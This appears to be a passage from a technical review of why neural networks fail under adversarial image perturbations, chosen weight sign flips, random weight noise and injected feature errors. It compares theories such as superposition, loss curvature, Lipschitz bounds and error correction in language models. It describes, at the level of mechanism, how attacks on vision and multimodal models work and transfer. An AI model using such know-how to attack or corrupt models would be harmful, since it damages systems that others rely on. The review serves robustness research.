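Stevinson and colleagues first trained small linear networks on artificial data. Each network had to add up the evidence for every class and pick the class with the most, using a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. They then ran an ordinary adversarial attack and compared the perturbations it found with those the formula gives. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, compared with zero for random directions.

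The formula and the attack could hardly have disagreed much, so their close agreement is not very impressive. In a linear network, the formula gives the slope of the difference between two scores, and the attack follows the slope of a loss built from the same scores.

In the control experiments, when the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example, meaning an input altered so that the network's answer changes but the true class does not. Adding classes without adding dimensions made the networks easier to fool. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's representation to stay at right angles to the others, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs. Superposition is evidently enough to make a network vulnerable.

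Their transfer experiment compared 45 pairs of networks under each of three conditions. The networks in a pair differed only in the random numbers from which training started. When the evidence for different classes varied independently, 5% of the perturbations transferred. When the evidence for some classes came in pairs, 33% did. When all the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to appear together, 98% did.

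This result matters for the shared-features explanation because networks with the same design, task and kind of data can have almost no weak points in common. When features occur independently in the data, many arrangements are equally good and each network learns a different one, but when features are correlated, only one arrangement is good and every network learns it. If the same is true of photographs, perturbations transfer because some things tend to appear together in the world, which constrains how networks arrange their concepts.

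To test whether this account applies to real images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on four sets of small photographs, with a narrow layer just before the classifier. For each successful attack, they measured how far the perturbation pushed each class's score and compared this with the push predicted from the readouts. They left out the original and new classes, whose scores have to change in any successful attack. The table shows the average correlation between the measured and predicted pushes.

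| Dataset | Classes | One dimension per five classes | One dimension per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| STL-10 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0.52 | 0.33 |

The highest correlations are the least surprising because the narrowest layer for CIFAR-10 has only two dimensions, which leaves a successful attack little choice of direction. If the readouts were spread evenly, picking at random among the directions that favour the new class would give an average correlation of about 0.64. With the 20 dimensions used for CIFAR-100, it would give only about 0.18, so the measured 0.61 is better evidence than the CIFAR-10 figures. The two-dimensional layer also lowered the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.3% to 58.7%, whereas the narrow layer lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by only about four percentage points.

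A narrow layer isn't strictly necessary. Stevinson and colleagues also trained transformers without one and increased *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. As the penalty rose, the number of directions that accounted for most of the variation in the features fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Networks that started from different random numbers arranged their classes similarly, as the explanation of transfer requires.

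The image experiments also show a limit of this explanation. Giving every class its own dimension removed the vulnerability in the artificial task, but having enough dimensions did not protect the photograph classifiers. The last layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 features for 1,000 classes, yet perturbations fool it almost every time, and the correlation of 0.16 comes from attacks that succeeded. Crowding in earlier layers might be responsible, or training might use far fewer dimensions than are available. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary, and they expect the mechanism to vary between attacks and models.

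Stevinson and colleagues' account concerns how a classifier's last layer reads out classes. Segmenters and captioners have different readouts, so the account so far explains little about transfer between tasks. Extending it to the middle layers would require a way to identify the concepts those layers store, and the researchers have only preliminary results on that.

### Perturbations from robust networks

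If networks share weaknesses because they learn similar features, training that makes their features more alike should also make perturbations transfer better. *Adversarial training*, which uses perturbed images with their correct labels, may have this effect. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 architectures this way in *Defense That Attacks*. For their main comparison, they computed perturbations of up to 16 brightness levels on four small networks and tested them on eight larger ones, using an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each network. The table gives the larger networks' average accuracy on 2,000 perturbed ImageNet photographs, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

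| Perturbations computed on | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained networks | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary networks | 48.1% | 32.9% |

The fair comparison is down each column, where the targets stay the same, because the two groups of targets in a row may already differ in accuracy on unaltered photographs. Perturbations from adversarially trained networks did slightly more harm to ordinary targets than perturbations from ordinary networks did. They did far more harm to adversarially trained targets, leaving accuracy 35 percentage points lower than perturbations from ordinary networks did. The advantage also appeared when the source was a convolutional network and the target a transformer, or the reverse.

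Awad and colleagues conclude that adversarial training gives networks similar robust features and therefore a shared weakness. The table fits this well, since the gain is largest when both networks have had the training. But Stevinson and colleagues, discussing earlier work, note that a robust network tends to respond to changes that mean something to a person, such as an altered outline or texture. A perturbation made against such a network might therefore remove real evidence of the dog instead of exploiting a quirk, and any competent classifier would then do worse, even without a shared flaw. Asking people to label the altered photographs quickly would help to separate these explanations, particularly as a limit of 16 levels allows visible changes.

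### Layers that fail separately

Even within one network, a perturbation can mislead a classifier that reads one layer but not a classifier that reads another. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) attached a linear classifier, called a probe, to each layer of a ResNet-152 that they had adapted to CIFAR-10. They changed pixels by up to 8 levels to make the network's final answer wrong. The probes on all but the last few layers remained nearly as accurate as before. For example, when the attack made the network classify a dog as a car, probes on the middle layers could still recognise the dog.

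Next they attacked the probes themselves. Accuracy fell to zero at the attacked layer but fell much less at distant ones. The layers formed roughly three groups, early, middle and late, and perturbations designed for one group generally didn't cause errors in the others.

This finding counts against the idea that disturbing the middle features spoils everything computed from them. The late layers get all their information about the image from those features, yet they still gave the right answer when the middle probe failed, so they must depend on different directions in the features than the probe does. The finding also makes it unlikely that ordinary label-based attacks transfer by disrupting the middle layers, since in this network those attacks left the middle layers' readouts mostly correct.

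The evidence comes from one network and one set of tiny photographs, so it may not generalize. It also doesn't directly contradict Nakka and Salzmann's results. An attack on a probe only has to move the features far enough, in the directions the probe uses, to change its output. Nakka and Salzmann's generator moves them as far as it can in any direction, which is more likely to disturb something the later layers use. Running their attack on the network with probes would show whether large changes in the middle layers spread to the late ones.

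*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) finds that altered images used against multimodal language models tend to rely on features specific to one model, so they transfer poorly to others.

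## What a general theory would have to explain

The experiments on weights, features and images leave at least six findings for a theory to account for:

- A few chosen sign flips can ruin a network that survives 100,000 random ones.
- Early layers are often the weak point, but not in every network.
- The same filtering of features can wipe out the score on one dataset and barely lower it on another.
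- Damaged networks fail in different ways, for example by misnaming an object or by missing it.
- Perturbations made against one network harm some other networks and hardly affect the rest.
- A network can cope with altered images and still fail when its features change directly.

### Curvature of the loss

Galil and colleagues justify flipping large weights with an argument about the loss. Take a single weight *w*, keep all the others fixed, and change it by a small amount Δ. The loss then changes by about

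*g*Δ + ½*H*Δ²

where *g* is the slope of the loss along that weight and *H* is its curvature, which measures how quickly the slope itself changes. Training stops near a point where the slope is zero, so the first term drops out. Reversing the sign turns *w* into −*w*, a change of −2*w*, and the loss rises by about

½*H*(−2*w*)² = 2*w*²*H*

With a curvature of 4, flipping the sign of a weight of 0.5 raises the loss by 2, but flipping the sign of a weight of 0.05 raises it by only 0.02.

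The formula can explain why ten chosen flips do more harm than 100,000 random ones, but only if *w*²*H* is extremely uneven. If the effects of separate flips simply add up, the average *w*²*H* of the ten chosen weights must be more than 10,000 times the average over all weights. If curvature were equal everywhere, the chosen weights would have to be more than 100 times as large as a typical one. Size alone is unlikely to account for the difference, so curvature probably varies a great deal too.

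The effects don't simply add up, however. Flipping two weights raises the loss by about

2*w*₁²*H*₁₁ + 2*w*₂²*H*₂₂ + 4*w*₁*w*₂*H*₁₂

where *H*₁₂ describes how the two weights interact. Galil and colleagues leave out the last term to get their simple rule. It can be negative, which fits their finding that a second flip in the same filter often undoes part of the damage.

Size can also mislead because networks with different weights can compute the same function. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) discusses this for networks that use ReLU, an activation function that keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling all the weights that lead into a ReLU unit, along with its constant term, and halving those that lead out of it leaves every answer unchanged. The incoming weights now look more dangerous, although flipping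 one has the same effect as before. The product *w*²*H* doesn't have this problem, because the curvature falls to a quarter when the weight doubles. The curvature account can therefore accommodate ShuffleNetV2, whose largest weights are harmless, provided that the curvature in its late layers is very low.

Rescaling also undermines a guarantee from Galil and colleagues, who show that flipping large weights must do at least a certain amount of damage if the loss curvature is above some positive value in every direction. Rescaling a ReLU network's weights as just described leaves its loss unchanged, so the curvature along that path is zero, and so is the guaranteed damage.

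The bigger difficulty is that the formula assumes a small change, while a flip moves a weight by twice its own size. Over that distance, the loss may no longer follow the formula's parabola. Pranto, Kim and colleagues tested a related idea in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) by training networks to have low curvature and then flipping every stored bit, one at a time. They called a weight erratic if flipping one of its bits removed more than a tenth of the accuracy. The table gives their results for small networks trained on handwritten digits.

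| Training method | Total curvature | Erratic weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 124 | 48.3% |
| AdaHessian | 127 | 47.7% |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 134 | 48.6% |
| Pranto and colleagues' own | 87 | 38.8% |

Pranto and colleagues conclude that earlier methods for lowering curvature don't protect against flipped bits. But in these networks the earlier methods hadn't lowered the curvature, and the one method that did also reduced the share of erratic weights. This supports the curvature account only weakly, because the curvature varied widely between training runs and most of the harmful flips were in exponent bits, far outside the range of the formula. The improvement was also mostly in the final layers, not the early ones where sign flips do the most harm in many vision networks.

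In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) added random noise of different strengths to all the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on the CIFAR-100 photographs. Its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.2% with the weakest noise and to 47.1% with the strongest. Sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network to keep its loss low at the worst nearby setting of the weights, gave the best protection against weak noise but did poorly against strong noise. A flat loss near the trained weights is evidently a poor guide to the loss further away, although Jacobson and colleagues attribute the poor result partly to strong perturbations making the gradients vanish during training.

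Even where the formula is accurate, it gives only the total rise in the loss. A detector's loss could rise by the same amount whether it mislabels a dog or misses it. The curvature also depends on the data and the head, so we can't use a curvature measured for a classifier to predict what the same flip would do to a segmenter.

### A ceiling on how errors grow

To explain why early layers might be weak points, Galil and colleagues suggest, as a possible intuition, that an early error passes through more layers and so has more chances to grow. The usual way to limit this growth is the *Lipschitz constant* of a layer, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs:

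|*f*(*a*) − *f*(*b*)| ≤ *L* |*a* − *b*|

Suppose that damage adds an error of size *e* to the features. After the next layer the error is at most *L*₁*e*, after the one following it is at most *L*₂*L*₁*e*, and after *n* layers it is at most

*e* × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × … × *L*ₙ

Ten layers, each with a Lipschitz constant of 1.5, can increase the error by a factor of up to about 58. If each constant is 0.9, at most 35% of the error can remain. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the standard way to compute this upper bound from the weights alone. The constant for a layer's weighted sums is the *spectral norm* of its weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. Common activation functions such as ReLU add no further stretch.

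The bound is higher for damage further from the output if every constant is above 1, and lower if every constant is below 1, so it doesn't imply that early damage is worse. *AG-REPA* (2026), a study of audio models, uses much the same argument to motivate its interest in early layers, and warns that later layers may amplify, preserve or shrink an error.

A high ceiling also doesn't mean that errors grow that much. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) points out that each layer's constant comes from the one direction it stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first feature and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so ten alternating layers have a ceiling of 1,024, but any error is the same size after the tenth layer as it was before the first.

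Kuang and colleagues give an even more extreme case with two ReLU units:

*y* = ReLU(1000*x*), *z* = ReLU(−1000*y*)

The ceiling is a million, but *y* is never negative, so the second unit always outputs zero and no error in *x* can affect it. In real networks, according to earlier work they cite, the product overestimated the best available limits by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰. Rescaling the units of a ReLU network can also make the ceiling arbitrarily high without changing the network's outputs. Sometimes the gap is much smaller. For one small network trained on handwritten digits, the product was 27, while a method that needs much more computation proved that the true constant was at most 18.

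A small upper bound is therefore a useful guarantee, and Kuang and colleagues get good results by keeping it small during training. A large bound doesn't rule out damage, but it also doesn't distinguish the few sign flips that ruin a network from the many that have no effect.

The idea of multiplying stretches does help explain one finding on the list. A network can be treated as two parts, one that computes features from the image and one that computes the answer from the features. If the first part shrinks small image changes to a hundredth of their size and the second stretches them by a factor of 50, the whole network halves them. The network then resists altered images, but it still multiplies an error added directly to its features by 50. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (Kumari, Singh and colleagues, 2019) found this kind of weakness in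 networks trained to withstand adversarial images, where small changes to the features still caused errors. Scale could explain part of the effect, because if the first part also shrinks the useful features, the same error is larger relative to them.

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) found that the share of features robust to ordinary image corruptions was high in the shallowest part of the network and fell with depth. This is consistent with the harm done by early sign flips. Early features may be hard to disturb through the image, yet changing their weights directly may still do a great deal of harm.

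### The typical growth of random errors

A theory that predicts damage needs the typical growth of an error, not only the worst case. Tarawneh (2026), in *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, estimates it for random noise. He adds noise to every weight matrix and to the activations that enter each layer, always as the same fraction η of their typical size. The *amplification* *G* is how strongly the network's output probabilities react per unit of very weak noise. Because the noise at different places is independent, the effects add up as squares:

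*G*² = *q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₙ

where each *q* is the contribution of one place in the network. If every layer contributes equally, four times as many layers only double *G*. Tarawneh then argues that accuracy depends only on the product η*G*, so that the noise needed to bring accuracy halfway down to chance is

η = Λ/*G*

with roughly the same constant Λ for every network.

The measurements fit the prediction well. Across 13 small network designs that he trained on images, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, Λ was 1.45 with a spread of 14%. In four versions of the language model GPT-2, where he measured the noise that halves accuracy, Λ was between 1.01 and 1.13. The smallest GPT-2 tolerated noise of 15% and the largest 30%, because amplification was half as strong in the largest. A single measurement on an undamaged network predicted when random damage would become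 serious, which neither the curvature formula nor the Lipschitz ceiling has done.

The theory also shows how architecture can affect how much noise a network tolerates. In one set of networks with skip connections, the tolerable noise fell from 38% to 20% as depth rose from 8 to 64 layers. When Tarawneh made each block's contribution smaller in deeper networks, tolerance stayed at about 40%.

The formula has limits, however. Two small Pythia language models responded nonlinearly even to 0.2% noise, so it didn't apply to them. A third model responded linearly but tolerated 2.5 times as much noise as the usual constant predicts, and Tarawneh has no explanation for this. The formula also doesn't account for the effect of training plain networks with noise. This training reduced amplification by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 at every depth, but it no longer improved tolerance in networks with 24 layers.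 The deeper networks must break down in some way that weak noise doesn't reveal.

Tarawneh also tested whether a larger lead for the correct class protects a network. He changed the typical lead by up to a factor of five, but the amount of noise the network could tolerate changed by at most 16%. At least for random noise, this is a problem for any account that explains collapse only by how close the scores are.

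*G* averages over random directions, which is its main limitation for the dispute over sign flips. It explains why networks tolerate so much random damage, but it can't be used to identify the ten weights whose signs matter. It also didn't reveal a weak early layer, since every hidden layer contributed about equally in the plain networks where Tarawneh measured the layers separately.

Some theories concern where an error spreads rather than how large it becomes. *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* (2026) argues that a fully connected layer spreads a local fault over all its outputs, while a convolution keeps it nearby. This could explain why a damaged image patch harms the results for one object but not another. The explanation doesn't apply in the same way to a flipped convolutional weight, which affects every position.

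### Layers that correct small errors

Language models may actively suppress small errors. Each layer adds to the residual stream, a running set of features that skip connections carry from one layer to the next. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found regions where small changes to this stream barely affect the output until they cross a fairly sharp boundary. These regions appeared during training and were absent from untrained models.

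In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested the theory that a model whose concepts are in superposition has to remove the interference between them without removing the concepts. If so, the model should tolerate changes in arbitrary directions better than changes along the direction of a concept. To find concept directions, they compared activations for matched sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They pushed the features in an early layer towards one concept, or towards a mixture of two, and recorded how far they had to push before the late features changed sharply.

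They describe the response by a sum over concepts:

*w*₁|*v*₁|*ᵖ* + *w*₂|*v*₂|*ᵖ* + …

Here *v*₁ is the part of the change along the first concept and *w*₁ is the model's sensitivity to it. When *p* is 2, as in the curvature account, an even mixture of two directions to which the model is equally sensitive has the same effect as a change of the same length along either one alone. When *p* is larger, the mixture has less effect. Across six language models, *p* was about 2.3 for the concept directions and about 2 for random ones.

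The result fits the theory, but the effect is small. With *p* = 2.3, an even mixture of two concepts needs to be only 5% longer than a pure change to have the same effect. If the formula also holds for many concepts at once, an even mixture of 100 would have to be 35% longer, which is far smaller than the gap between ten chosen flips and 100,000 random ones. Differences in the sensitivities *w* matter more. By one measure, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found responses to some directions about 70 times as large as to others, and the theory doesn't predict which directions those will be.

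Other studies of language models also found that errors can shrink, but they differ on where this happens. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), a change injected into the residual stream faded over the later layers. In *Chaos in reason* (2026), a small change grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle of the network and shrank near the end. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) found that the growth of a fairly large change depended on its direction. Direction hardly mattered for a change of 10⁻¹⁰, which grew by a very large factor. The rounding of stored numbers probably dominates at that scale, so this result is weak evidence about the effects of sign flips or altered photographs.

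Error correction is hard to reconcile with the vulnerability of early layers. If later layers remove errors, the network should survive early damage most easily, because more layers remain to correct it. One possible explanation is that a harmful flip pushes the features over the boundary of a stable region, where correction stops. Testing this would require measuring the boundaries in a vision network before and after a flip.

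### Where the change, the cause and the repair are

All these theories assume that it makes sense to ask which layer is weak. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, show that the answer depends on what "weak" means. They gave language models school mathematics problems containing typing errors, scanning errors and similar faults, and measured three things at each depth:

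- *Sensitivity* is how far the faults turn the layer's features away from their direction for the clean text.
- *Causality* is how many failed problems the model solves after the experimenters replace the layer's features with those for the clean text.
- *Repair* is how much accuracy improves after they train a small add-on to a group of neighbouring layers.

In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3, the two models where the replacement method worked reliably, the more sensitive layers tended to be the less causal ones, with a rank correlation between −0.72 and −0.88. Substituting clean features helped most in the early layers, up to about the eighth. But in Phi-3.5, the examples that failed differed most from those that survived at layers 28 to 32, near the end of the network.

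The table shows how much the add-ons change accuracy with faulty text, in percentage points. The "early and middle" column gives the result for the most harmful group of layers in that part of each model.

| Model | Early and middle layers, worst group | Deepest layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | −5.3 | +0.2 | −8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −7.8 | +0.3 | −13.6 |
| Llama-3 | −6.4 | +1.1 | −9.9 |

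The deepest layers were the best place for a repair only because a repair there did no harm. Labiosa and colleagues attribute the losses to what they call cascade disruption, in which an add-on in an early layer also changes the features of clean text, so every later layer receives inputs it wasn't trained on. Their measurements support this, since early add-ons disturbed the features of clean text the most.

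Some details complicate this summary. Neighbouring layers in a network resemble each other, so each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent points. In Phi-3.5, the add-ons covering the layers where clean features helped most lower performance by only 0.9 to 1.4 points, much less than those a little deeper. This model's strong negative correlation is also puzzling, because Labiosa and colleagues describe its features as changing most in the early layers, where restoring them helped. The pattern is easier to understand in Llama-3, where the change builds up with depth.

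Even with these doubts, the study shows that it is risky to assume the module whose features change most is the weak point. In a sign-flip experiment, the researchers know which layer they damaged, but the largest change may appear in a much later layer, and the best place for a repair may be different from both. Restoring the original weight would repair the damage perfectly, whereas training a new layer to compensate could do further harm.

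A comparison of two language models also bears on the common-cause claim. Faults in the input text moved Llama-3's final features about four times as far as Phi-3.5's, but Llama-3 kept 87% to 90% of its correct answers and Phi-3.5 only 60% to 72%. The larger feature change therefore went with the smaller loss of correct answers. However, nobody has made the same three maps for a vision network with several heads.

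### How the theories compare

The theories mostly describe different steps between the damage and the wrong answer. For a small feature change *δ*, those steps fit into one formula for the change in a score:

*w* · (*J*ₙ … *J*₂*J*₁*δ*)

Each matrix *J* describes what one later layer does to a small change in its input, and *w* is the readout in the head. The Lipschitz ceiling depends only on the most that each *J* can stretch a change, while amplification is an average over random changes. The account of linear heads is about the angle between *w* and the change that reaches the head. Superposition is one possible reason why separately trained networks might have similar angles.

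Superposition doesn't explain why extra dimensions failed to protect photograph classifiers from adversarial images. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), widening a transformer's last layer did raise accuracy on ordinary corrupted images from 50% to 77%.

In the table, "partly" means that a theory covers one side of a finding or needs an assumption that nobody has confirmed.

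| Finding | Curvature | Lipschitz ceiling | Amplification | Error correction | Linear head | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few chosen flips are fatal, many random ones often aren't | Partly | Leaves open | Partly, random damage only | Partly | Partly, feature changes only | Leaves open |
| Early layers are often but not always weak | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Contradicts, unless the damage is too large to correct | Leaves open | Leaves open |
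| Harm depends on the dataset | Partly | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Partly | Partly |
| Tasks fail in different ways | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Explains | Leaves open |
| Perturbations transfer only in part | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Partly | Explains in small networks |
| Resisting altered images doesn't protect features | Leaves open | Explains how it can happen | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open |
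| The layers that change most aren't the ones to restore or repair | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Partly | Partly | Leaves open |
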